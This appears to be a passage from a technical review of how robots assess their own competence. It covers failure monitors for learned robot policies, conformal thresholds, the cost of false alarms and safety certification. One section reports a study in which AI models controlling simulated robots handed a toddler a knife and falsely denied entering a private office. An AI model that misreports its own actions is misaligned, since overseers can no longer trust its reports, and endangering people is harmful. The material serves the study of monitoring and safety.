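| 1 | 50% | 1.2 | 60 + 96 = 156 seconds | Yes |
| 2 | 30% | 1.5 | 60 + 120 = 180 seconds | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | 2.5 | 60 + 200 = 260 seconds | No |

The matches that predict success have a combined weight of 80%, so the robot estimates an 80% chance of finishing in time. This method combines dozens of separate checks, weighted by past results, into one number. It only works if the robot has data from past runs of a similar task.

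### Three tests of assumption tracking

Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots and a real one, each time with conditions that differed between training and testing.

| Robot | Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot with an overhead camera | Reach a charger within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | 82 runs in two mazes | 82 runs in two other mazes |
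| Simulated robot on a grid | Reach a goal with a limited number of moves and collisions | Worlds that differed from the robot's assumptions in at most one respect | Worlds that differed in two respects |
| Robot arm | Arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds | 30 runs, 20 with altered camera settings | 30 runs, 20 with altered camera settings |

In the first study, the researchers disturbed the camera image and the wheels by varying amounts. The more violations the checkers detected per second, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. Cao and colleagues measure how well the predicted chance of success separated runs that met the time limit from runs that didn't, but they don't report how many seconds the predictions were off by. By halfway through the allowed time, the separation was good in all three studies.

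The robots with a view of the whole scene could often predict failure near the start of a task. The robot on the grid sensed only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around before it could detect that its assumptions were wrong. Alignment checkers were more useful than progress checkers early in a task, because there was little progress to measure.

Sudden changes showed where each kind of checker fails. When the researchers added noise to the camera image after 60 seconds, the forecast based on alignment checkers fell at once, but the forecast based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had been doing well until then. In another run, they damaged a wheel far more severely than in any training run. The alignment checkers detected the damage, but the robot still predicted success because the most similar past runs involved milder faults. In the earlier paper,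 this robot's checkers recorded only whether an assumption held, not how badly it failed, which may have made the severe fault look like a mild one.

For the first minute, a person moved each block away just as the robot arm reached for it. Training had included nothing like this, and the checker that should have detected moving objects didn't work properly. The forecast based on alignment checkers still predicted success. The progress checkers, which detected only that the blocks weren't getting into place, led to a forecast of failure within 30 to 40 seconds. Once the person stopped, the arm finished the job in time.

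Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot may rely on a huge number of assumptions. Checking them all could take more computing than making the decisions, and designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. Cao and colleagues accept that nobody can list every assumption, and use progress checkers to cover the ones left out. The experiment with the blocks supports this approach, but it also shows a limitation, since a progress checker can't detect a problem until the robot has started to fail.

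The method also takes a lot of programming. Gautam and colleagues needed about 1,100 lines of code to make their simulated robot navigate and more than 2,700 to make it assess itself. Fewer checkers may be enough. In the navigation study, the sensor checkers alone separated successes from failures well, partly because a bad camera image also affected the checks on the map and the motors. But overlapping checkers can make up for one another's errors. In one run with the robot arm, a slight change in the light set off the checkers for brightness and the state of the table, but the checkers for missing blocks detected no problem. The robot continued to predict success and finished the task in just under a minute.

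### Whether reports help the people in charge

Frasca and colleagues built a robot that answers questions about its abilities in ordinary language. It stores each action as a script that lists the steps, the conditions that must hold before, during and after it, and the probability of success. For example, the script for dancing requires the robot to stay standing throughout and lists a 90% chance of success.

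If the robot has no record for a whole action, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Ten steps with a 95% chance each give about 60%. This assumes the steps fail independently, which isn't true if the battery is weak. The robot assumes a 50% chance for any basic movement it has never tried. If it had just learned a dance with seven steps and tried none of them, it would put its chance at 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. That figure reflects a lack of experience, but a person who asked whether the robot could do the dance would probably take it to mean that it can't.

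During a task, the robot checks that the required conditions still hold. Afterwards, it keeps a record of every step, with the reason for any failure, so it can explain what happened and update its probabilities. Frasca and colleagues demonstrated the dialogues on Nao, a small humanoid robot, as a proof of concept. They did not test whether the answers help people make better decisions.

The best evidence on that question comes from an online experiment described by Israelsen and colleagues, in which 255 people supervised the doughnut truck in a simulation. Participants saw a map showing the truck, the gang and the destination, and then approved or cancelled the delivery. Some also received the truck's outcome score, its solver score, or both, expressed in words, while a control group received neither. Participants earned more for successful deliveries, with a heavy penalty for approving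 a delivery that ended in capture and a light one for cancelling.

Participants who received both scores completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more. The reports therefore improved decisions as well as trust, which matters because a report that raised only trust could lead people to approve deliveries they should cancel. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small rise in trust appropriate for a truck with such a difficult job. A later study that also included randomly generated reports had similar results, which makes it less likely that people benefit just from seeing a report.

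In the doughnut experiment, people decided only before the truck set out. A report made then can be out of date a minute later if debris falls across the road. Running the full outcome assessment continuously would keep the report current but take too much computing. Conlon and colleagues therefore used the model-quality check, which takes less computing, to determine when to repeat the full assessment. Whenever the check's score falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and sends its supervisor a new confidence rating, from "very bad" to "very good".

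They compared seven thresholds on a simulated drive that the robot was supposed to finish within 60 seconds. It met rough ground after about 20 seconds and a wall after about 40 seconds, neither of which was in its model. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which took more computing time but kept the reports closer to what the robot would have reported if it had reassessed itself at every step. The comparison does not show whether the reports predicted the result correctly.

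The model check took 0.003 seconds, but each full reassessment took 46 seconds on average, which is most of the time allowed for the whole drive. Conlon and colleagues left this time out when they measured how long the robot drove. A rescue robot in a collapsing building couldn't ignore the delay, so the method needs much faster simulation before it can support urgent decisions.

They also demonstrated the system with a human supervisor. An obstacle blocked the robot's path, and the supervisor had to steer the robot around it by remote control and then let it continue alone. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew how the system worked, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the reports would lead other operators to take control at the right moment.

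## Self-assessment in robots run by large learned models

The wheeled robot in Conlon's experiments could compare its position with a prediction because its designers had given it an explicit model of the ground. Many newer robots have no such model and run on a single learned policy, often called a vision-language-action model. The policy follows an instruction such as "put the knife in the bowl" by planning one short stretch of arm movements at a time. π0.5, an openly available policy from the company Physical Intelligence, is a widely studied example.

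This removes most of the places where engineers used to attach a monitor. They could check a pedestrian detector against a laser, or a planner against a slower planner. A learned policy outputs only numbers that tell the joints how to move, without a list of objects or a route to check. More than one set of numbers can be correct, because an arm can successfully pass a cup on either side. Looking for unusual movements is also unreliable, since they may be fine, while a smooth, ordinary movement may be heading for the wrong object. Engineers can see whether a whole run succeeded, but finding the moment it went wrong is slow and has to be done by hand.

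A monitor can still use three kinds of evidence. The first is the policy's internal activity, meaning the values that pass between the layers of its network. The second is the robot's behaviour, such as whether successive plans agree and whether the task is moving forward. The third is a verbal judgement from a model, either the one that controls the robot or another that watches the scene.

### Reading progress from internal activity

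Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested whether the internal activity of π0.5 reveals how far a task has advanced. They fed successful demonstrations through the policy, recorded the activity at each moment, and labelled that moment with the share of the run still to come:

remaining share = 1 − *t* / *T*

Here *t* is the time elapsed and *T* is the length of the run. Ten seconds into a 40-second run, 75% remains. A computer can add these labels without human help. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to predict the remaining share. The probe multiplies each activity value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and it has only about 2,000 weights.

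While the robot works, the monitor compares the probe's reading with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length *μ*:

score = probe's reading − (1 − *t* / *μ*)

If successful runs take 40 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 20 seconds. A reading of 80% remaining gives a score of 0.3, which sets off an alarm if the threshold is 0.25. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and no alarm.

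The group tested this on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, half of them failures. Each run's highest score separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.909. SAFE, a monitor that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, reached 0.930 on the same runs. SAFE trains a small network to predict failure directly from the policy's internal activity, so it needs examples of failure (300 in this test), while the progress probe needs only successful runs. On tasks left out of the monitors' training, the two performed about equally, with AUCs of 0.900 for the probe and 0.896 for SAFE.

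Some of the probe's success may come from how long a run has lasted. Once a run has lasted longer than average, the expected remaining share drops below zero, so the score of any unfinished run keeps rising whatever the robot is doing. Failed runs tend to be long because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. The AUC for telling failing moments from sound ones depends less on a run's total length, and it was lower, at 0.788. Scoring a plain timer on the same runs would show how much the internal activity adds.

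The alarms also came fairly late. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the probe had detected 19% of failures by the halfway point, 54% by three quarters of the way through and 64% by the end. A version of SAFE that keeps a memory of earlier moments had detected 37%, 59% and 72% by the same points.

On a real robot arm, the results varied widely by task. The AUC for telling failing moments from sound ones was 0.92 when the arm moved an open bag of sweets, but only 0.26, much worse than guessing, when it poured coffee beans. Spilled beans take up very little of the image, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the policy's activity barely changes when they fall. Yet the AUC for pouring was 0.84 when the researchers left that task out of the probe's training. They had only ten failures and ten successes per task, so the individual figures may be unreliable.

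π0.5 is built on PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text. In one comparison, a probe fitted to PaliGemma's activity separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.88, while one fitted to π0.5's activity reached 0.93. Learning to produce movements seems to have added information to the model's internal activity about whether those movements are working, though the group studied only this policy.

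### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE learns from the outcome of each run and labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object that much of a failed run may be sound. For example, a robot putting a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot correctly and drop it only at the end. SAFE's labels then teach the monitor to treat the correct grasp as a sign of failure.

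Their alternative, Hide-and-Seek, also learns only from the outcomes of whole runs, but it makes a weaker assumption. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, without specifying where the peak should be. The method then finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score, treats that as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. Hide-and-Seek improved accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best earlier monitor trained on labelled outcomes, and its alarms came close to the moments people had marked as the start of the failure.

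### Checking whether successive plans agree

A monitor can also track what the robot does instead of the policy's internal activity. Sentinel, a 2024 monitor that Agia (2026) describes at length in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, has one check for failures in which the robot behaves erratically and another for failures in which it moves smoothly but makes no progress. It needs no examples of failure.

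The check for erratic behaviour, called STAC, relies on these policies planning further ahead than they act. A policy might plan 16 movements, carry out the first eight and then plan 16 more. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period, so the monitor can compare them.

STAC draws many plans from the policy at each planning step and compares the new collection with the previous one. Comparing only one plan from each step would cause false alarms, because a policy that is equally likely to pass a cup on either side may choose left the first time and right the second. If half the plans in both collections go left and half go right, the collections match and the policy is consistent. If nearly all the old plans reach for the cup and nearly all the new ones pull away, the collections don't match. A robot whose plans keep changing like this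 is probably failing at its task.

A policy can also be consistently wrong. If every plan reaches for the fork instead of the knife, STAC detects no inconsistency. For such cases, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge from recent images whether the robot is making progress on its task.

The consistency check has done badly with recent policies when used alone. In simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, its AUC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance. This is a fair test of STAC but not of Sentinel, because the comparison left out the half of Sentinel that checks for progress. The consistency check is also slow because it draws many plans. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports 224 milliseconds per check, more than three times as long as π0.5 needs to plan its movements.

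### FAIL-Detect, FIPER and ReAP compared

FAIL-Detect and FIPER, both from 2025, learn what successful runs look like and treat departures from them as warnings. FAIL-Detect reduces the policy's inputs and outputs to a single score for how unusual they are. FIPER combines two warning signs, the novelty of what the robot observes and the spread of the movements the policy proposes, which reflects the policy's uncertainty.

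ReAP also estimates what the robot's next movements will lead to. One network learns from images of successful and failed runs to estimate the current risk. Its training target stays at zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from zero to one during a failed one, which is another way to avoid the problem with SAFE's labels. A second network takes the current scene and the proposed movements and predicts how the first network would represent the resulting scene. The monitor can then estimate the risk of that scene before the robot moves. It raises an alarm if the current or predicted risk is too high.

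Liu and colleagues tested the monitors with four combinations of policy and simulated tasks, and the following table averages the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a monitor catches and the share of successes that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 50%. In the last column, a missed failure counts as an alarm at the end of the run.

| Monitor | Runs needed for training | Balanced accuracy | Average point of first alarm in failed runs |
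|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successful | 68% | 65% of the way through |
| FIPER | Successful | 77% | 60% |
| SAFE | Successful and failed | 70% | 59% |
| ReAP | Successful and failed | 80% | 40% |

ReAP's main advantage is early warning. FIPER was more accurate in three of the four combinations, though in one by only 0.1 percentage points. ReAP has the higher average because of the fourth, where it scored 78% and FIPER 60%. In tests on a real robot, ReAP scored 71% and FIPER 51% when the robot folded cloth, 90% and 76% when it stacked plates, and both scored 80% when it picked up cubes.

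The predictions depend on the proposed movements. When the researchers replaced those movements with ones from another run of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy with one policy fell from 76% to 67%.

An early alarm is of little use if successful runs also trigger it. With one policy, STAC raised its first alarm an average of 24% of the way through failed runs, well before ReAP did, but its balanced accuracy was only 58%.

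Monitors that learn only from successes can mistake a new task for a failing one. In simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, FAIL-Detect's AUC was 0.904 on tasks included in its training and 0.634 on others. The AUC for the part of FIPER that measures the scene's novelty fell from 0.874 to 0.661. The part that measures the spread of proposed movements showed no such drop, scoring 0.843 on new tasks. An engineer whose robot will face new tasks therefore has reason to prefer signals about the policy's choices over signals about the scene.

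Rankings also change between studies, and sometimes within one. For the real arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.78 for progress probes and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, but their scores for the six individual tasks average 0.72 for the probes and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. On tasks left out of training, the probes scored clearly higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.69.

### What models report about the scene and themselves

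A general-purpose vision-language model can watch a recording of a robot and give a verdict in words on whether it succeeded, without training on that robot or access to its policy. Research teams already use such verdicts to reward robots during training, to filter data and to decide when a robot should try again. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable these verdicts are, using 13 models and 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, of which 1,176 were failures.

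The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Newer models may do better. The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored between 50% and 63%, each worse than the general model it was built from. One of them called almost every attempt a failure, so it scored perfectly on a data source that contained only failures and close to chance on the others.

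The visual evidence mattered most. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. No model scored above 60% on a set of such assembly tasks, where the decisive detail may cover only a few dozen pixels. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, which is the worse bias for a monitor because failures go undetected. Their wrong answers came with longer reasoning than their right ones.

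Cropping each image to the area that determines the outcome raised the best model's balanced accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 others wrong. A majority vote of the three strongest models reached 78% overall, but only 55% on assembly. Some of the missing evidence isn't visible in the images. Four of the sources had recorded force or sound, which the test didn't use.

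These models judged finished attempts by other systems. A model that controls a robot can also report on its own conduct, and it may give a false report even when it knows or suspects the truth. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when given text descriptions of the situations, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had.

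Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figures don't estimate how often robots would fail this way in homes or offices. The gap between the results in text and on the robot matters more, because a developer who tested honesty only in conversation would have found almost no problem.

The two examples call for different remedies. A model that doesn't recognise a knife, or that reports "no change" after its robot has dropped a mop, lacks the information for a correct report, which better cameras, closer views or more training might supply. In the office runs, the model had at least registered that it might have gone in, and could have reported that possibility, but left it out of its answer. More accurate perception wouldn't correct such a report, and could even make the model more certain of what its report denied.

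A researcher needs evidence from outside the report to tell the two apart. A log of the robot's position shows whether the report is false, but not why. If the model's reasoning or internal activity also shows that it had registered the office, then the report left out information the model had. This is a practical reason to use monitors like progress probes, which don't depend on the model's account of itself. In a safety-critical system, the model's denial shouldn't be enough to cancel an alarm from another source.

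### Setting the threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold, but failures are so rare and varied that engineers often have only successful runs to set it with. Conformal prediction can set the threshold from those runs with a statistical guarantee. It works with any score, even one that isn't a calibrated probability.

Suppose a robot has completed *n* successful runs, and the engineer records the highest score in each. The engineer wants false alarms in no more than a share *a* of future successful runs. The rule is to sort the recorded scores and set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest, where

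*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up

With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds the 95th smallest.

The proof is a counting argument. If the next run succeeds, its highest score can be ranked with the other 99. Provided the new run is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old scores only if it takes one of places 96 to 100, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, the chance is (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1), and the rule chooses *k* so that this is never more than *a*.

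By the same formula, a limit of 5% requires at least 19 successful runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. With only ten runs, *k* would be 11, and there is no 11th score. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have collected. With one particular set of 99, the true false-alarm rate will typically be about two percentage points above or below 5%.

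Using each run's highest score matters because a robot may check itself hundreds of times in a run. If the engineer allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks were independent, 99.4% of runs with 100 checks would have at least one false alarm. Scores also drift during a normal run, so Park and colleagues let the threshold vary with time while keeping the limit on false alarms for the run as a whole. ReAP sets separate thresholds for current and predicted risk and warns if either is crossed. If each threshold allows false alarms in 5% of runs, the two together could produce them in up to 10%.

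The guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't limit missed failures, because the calculation used no failed runs. A monitor that scored each run at random would still meet the guarantee, raising false alarms in 5% of successful runs while catching only 5% of failures. With at least 19 failed runs, an engineer can use the same counting to choose a threshold low enough to catch 95% of failures. But that threshold may be far below the one that limits false alarms, in which case meeting both targets requires a score that better separates failed runs from successful ones.

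The proof also assumes that the new run is of the same kind as the old ones. If a robot moves to a kitchen with different lighting, even its successful runs may get higher scores, and false alarms can then exceed the limit by any amount. The guarantee is therefore weakest under such distribution shift, when a robot most needs to know its limits. Navasardyan and colleagues identify this shift as the open problem for monitors of learned policies, since monitors that use internal activity become less accurate with clutter, new lighting, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions.

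### Planners that ask for help

A robot can use the same method to decide when to ask a question. Ren and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, showed this in 2023 with KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. The language model proposes several steps. The system presents them as a multiple-choice question, adds the option "none of these", and records the probability the model assigns to each answer.

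To set the threshold, engineers collect example situations in which they know the right answer. The score for each is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that answer. The *k*-th smallest score, found as before, is the threshold *q*. In use, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

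Suppose *q* is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 30%. A person tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the table. The model assigns 48% to the plastic bowl and 44% to the metal one. Both are above 30%, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had asked for the plastic bowl and the model had assigned it 90%, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

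With a limit of 5%, the options kept include the right one in at least 95% of situations, so the robot takes the right step at least 95% of the time if the person always chooses correctly. This guarantee limits errors rather than false alarms, as the one for monitors does, because KnowNo is calibrated on right answers and not on successful runs. If the language model is overconfident, the threshold loosens and the robot asks more questions. Poor self-knowledge then takes up people's time, but the guarantee still holds.

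The 95% guarantee applies to all situations together, not separately to those in which the robot acts alone. If the robot asked for help in 80% of cases and all the errors fell in the other 20%, a quarter of its unaided decisions would be wrong. The guarantee fails if the person chooses badly or the robot's arm can't carry out the chosen step.

Later researchers tried to reduce the number of questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac had the language model consult explanations of similar past cases before it rated the options, which helped it distinguish real ambiguity from its own confusion. Researchers also extended conformal thresholds from single choices to whole runs. FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE all use them to decide when a score is high enough to raise an alarm.

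### What an alarm is worth

A correct alarm improves the outcome only if the robot can respond usefully. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this in simulation, where researchers can return to the same moment repeatedly. They saved the complete state of the robot and its policy at regular points during 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and started 128,340 new runs from those points. In some, the policy carried on. In others, the robot first followed a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, sometimes lowered its gripper and let go, and then drew back its arm.

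A moment counted as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least an even chance of finishing the task in the time left. One policy failed 66 times on a set of altered tasks. Only 14 of those failures contained a recoverable moment if the policy carried on, but 34 did if the robot could also use the recovery routine. In other conditions, the routine made recovery less likely. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the fallback as well as the monitor.

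A simpler response is to stop, reset the scene and start again. This saves the rest of a doomed attempt, but after a false alarm it throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out the false-alarm rate at which the savings and the losses cancel out. Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail and *d* the share of failures that the monitor catches. Then

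break-even rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* × (time saved per caught failure) / (time lost per false alarm)

A hypothetical robot fails in 10% of attempts. A successful attempt takes 20 seconds, a failed one runs until the 40-second time limit, and a reset takes 60 seconds. Without a monitor, the robot needs about 31 seconds on average to complete the task, including resets and repeated attempts. If a false alarm stops a good attempt after 10 seconds, the robot spends 60 seconds resetting and about 31 seconds completing the task, instead of the 10 seconds it needed to finish, so the false alarm adds about 81 seconds.

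A monitor that caught every failure at the start would save 40 seconds per failure, so its break-even false-alarm rate is 1/9 × 40 / 81, or about 5.5%. A monitor that catches 70% of failures, 24 seconds into each, saves only 16 seconds per caught failure, and its break-even rate is about 1.5%. With a conformal threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the second monitor could meet the guarantee and still make the robot slower than it would be without one.

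The real figures were similar. Under the costs that the researchers assumed, even an ideal detector could tolerate false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. They also compared actual monitors with never intervening. The monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but worse in all 15 comparisons on the cost of completing the task.

Research on language-model agents, which carry out tasks on computers, also suggests that predicting failures accurately need not prevent them. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, Vasudev and colleagues found that interventions rescued some failing runs but disrupted others that would have succeeded. For example, if 20 of 100 runs would fail, a monitor might catch 16 of them and raise false alarms in eight of the other 80. If intervening rescues a quarter of the 16 failing runs and ruins half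 of the eight good ones, it saves four runs and loses four. The number of failures doesn't change, even though two thirds of the alarms were correct, a far higher share than most monitors can achieve when failures are rare.

Every failure in the *RESCUE* experiments ended with the robot running out of time, so the failures wasted only time. Many failures outside a simulator do more harm. If each failure of the invented robot also broke something worth ten minutes of its time, and catching a failure always prevented the damage, the break-even rate for the second monitor would rise from 1.5% to about 32%. But the monitor can prevent damage only if it warns before the breakage, and it warns 24 seconds into a 40-second attempt.

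## Why a verifiable safety claim depends on self-assessment

A company that wants to run robots around people has to show that they are safe, even if the monitors it needs make them slower. Outsiders can verify this only if the company claims something definite, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures under stated conditions. Some safety researchers argue that a robot in an open environment can't support such a claim unless it checks itself while it works. The argument has four steps:

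1. An open environment produces more situations than anyone can test.
2. Evidence of safety therefore holds only under stated conditions.
3. Something must check, during use, that those conditions hold.
4. Where no person is watching, the machine must do it.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start with certification, in which an independent body decides that a system complies with the rules and that its risk is acceptable. Once the robot is in use, it and its surroundings change, so the assumptions behind the certificate may no longer hold. They therefore want the robot to perform "self-certification", meaning that it assesses "whether the system remains within the bounds under which it was certified". The robot couldn't renew its own certificate, but it could detect that it was about to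 leave those bounds and act to keep the problem from getting worse.

Simon Burton, then a safety expert at the engineering company Bosch, similarly wrote in a blog post for the University of York that "a perfect assurance argument will never be possible during design time". Engineers therefore have to monitor performance in the field, which can expose weaknesses in the learned software and wrong assumptions about its environment.

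### Why evidence comes with conditions

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) defines an open context as an environment that designers can't specify fully enough to say what the system should do in every set of conditions. Such an environment changes over time and keeps producing cases that nobody foresaw. Testing every case is impossible, but a safety claim doesn't require it, because a random sample of journeys can put a limit on the failure rate. That limit applies only to the kind of journey sampled, so we can learn very little about safety on ice from a million hours of driving in dry weather.

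*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, expresses a safety claim as a contract:

for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) holds

*M* is the learned model, and *A* is the set of assumptions about where and how the system operates. *G* is the guarantee, for example that the model locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. Because models make mistakes, the paper requires the guarantee to hold only with a high enough probability.

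The contract does not cover inputs for which *A* is false. Suppose a robot fails dangerously once in a million hours when the assumptions hold. If it spends 0.1% of its time outside them unnoticed, and fails there once in 200 hours, those failures add five per million hours. The total is six times the claimed rate, although the claim is still true. A company that wants to make a claim about real journeys, not only those that meet the assumptions, therefore needs some way to keep the robot within those assumptions.

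### Whether the machine has to do the checking

The robot doesn't always have to make the check itself. A fence keeps people away from a factory robot, so the robot needn't look for them. A dispatcher can read the weather forecast and keep delivery robots indoors. Fisher and colleagues are mainly concerned with highly autonomous systems, where a human operator probably can't step in quickly. Even a driver sitting in the car may take too long to resume control.

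The field monitoring that Burton recommends also works too slowly for some dangers. A manufacturer might discover from fleet records that its cars misjudge wet cobblestones, and ban them from such streets the following week, but that doesn't help a car that is on wet cobblestones now. The machine has to check for itself only those conditions that can change faster than anyone outside it can respond.

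There are also conditions that the machine can't check. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) defines ontological uncertainty as complete ignorance of something relevant, when neither the system nor the people assessing it know that anything is missing. It concludes that only measures external to the system can resolve this uncertainty. A robot can check a list of assumptions, but if nobody thought to include mirrored walls, it may pass every check and still drive towards its own reflection. Self-assessment therefore can't replace incident reports, inspections and other outside sources of knowledge, which add new items to the list.

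### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose a company wants to show directly that its robots fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour, then

chance of no failure in *T* hours = e^(−*rT*)

If *r* is one in a million, this chance falls to 5% after about three million hours. A robot that barely exceeded the limit would therefore have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, which is what 95% confidence means here.

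One robot running day and night would take about 342 years to collect three million hours, while a fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Fisher and colleagues cite a typical aviation limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show. If the company changes the software, it has to start again or argue that the old hours still count.

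A monitor seems to offer a shortcut. If the base system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of those errors, then

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

so only one error in a million hours goes undetected. Showing that the base system errs less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours. To test the monitor, engineers collect failures of the base system and check that it catches them all. A monitor that misses 1% of failures would catch *n* independent ones in a row with a probability of 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 299.

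If the base system fails only once in 10,000 hours, 299 failures take about 2.99 million hours to occur naturally, so collecting them saves almost no time compared with driving for three million hours. This approach saves time only if engineers can produce failures faster, by simulating them or deliberately causing faults. The strength of the evidence then depends on how closely those failures resemble the ones that occur in use.

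The failures also have to be independent. If 299 images of missed pedestrians come from one foggy drive, they may provide little more evidence than a single image. Having 95% confidence in each of the two results guarantees only 90% confidence that both are right. To be 95% confident in the product, the company could aim for 97.5% in each part, which takes 368 failures and about 37,000 hours.

The monitors described earlier also missed far more than 1% of failures. The combined monitor in Kuhn's test drives caught about 86%, which would reduce undetected errors about sevenfold instead of a hundredfold. The calculation also assumes that every alarm leads to safety. If the fallback fails in 1% of the cases where the monitor warns in time, the overall rate doubles to about two in a million hours. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that warned constantly would pass the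 test of 299 failures.

### When one cause defeats both parts

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the base system does. Suppose 10% of the base system's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as dirt on a camera that both of them use. The monitor misses all of those errors and 1% of the rest:

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

Undetected errors then occur at a rate of 1.09 per 100,000 hours, about eleven times the rate in the simple calculation. Even if the monitor caught every error without a shared cause, the rate would still be one per 100,000 hours. If only 1% of errors had a shared cause, the rate would be about twice that in the simple calculation.

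A test on 299 failures would almost certainly reveal this problem if a tenth of them involved dirty cameras. But the collection could easily leave those failures out if engineers invent the failures themselves, since they may not think of the shared cause, or if they use a reference sensor with the same blind spot, like the camera and laser that both fail to detect a glass door.

Two parts can also fail together without a single identifiable cause. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, gives a general formula from an earlier model by Littlewood and Miller:

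chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails + covariance

The covariance is positive if situations that are difficult for one part tend to be difficult for the other. For example, one situation in 100 might be hard, with each part failing in half of the hard situations and in none of the easy ones. Each part then fails in 0.5% of all situations. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure in one situation in 40,000, but both parts actually fail together in one in 400, a hundred times as often. Rushby notes that the covariance is hard to estimate, and that the formula applies to a system and its monitor as well as to two redundant systems.

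Engineers reduce the covariance by making the parts different. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, reports that the main concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. It also warns against relying on calibrated uncertainty as the only safeguard, because the estimates get worse under distribution shift, when an independent check matters most. A robot's confidence in its own detections is particularly weak as an independent check, since the same network produces both.

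### Monitors simple enough to verify

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid estimating the covariance in one special case. They pair a conventional component, which presumably contains faults, with one so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, state the resulting bound:

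chance that both fail ≤ chance that A fails × probability that B is not perfect

The probabilities can be multiplied here because whether B is perfect is fixed by its design and doesn't depend on how difficult the situation is. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and engineers put the chance that B is imperfect at 1%, the limit is again one in a million. But the 1% is now the estimated chance that the monitor has any fault at all, whereas before it was the share of failures that the monitor misses.

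A learned monitor that misses even a few failures is certainly imperfect, so the second factor is 1 and the monitor does not lower the bound. To lower it, engineers need a simpler monitor, such as a program that compares a speed with a limit, in which they can plausibly rule out every fault.

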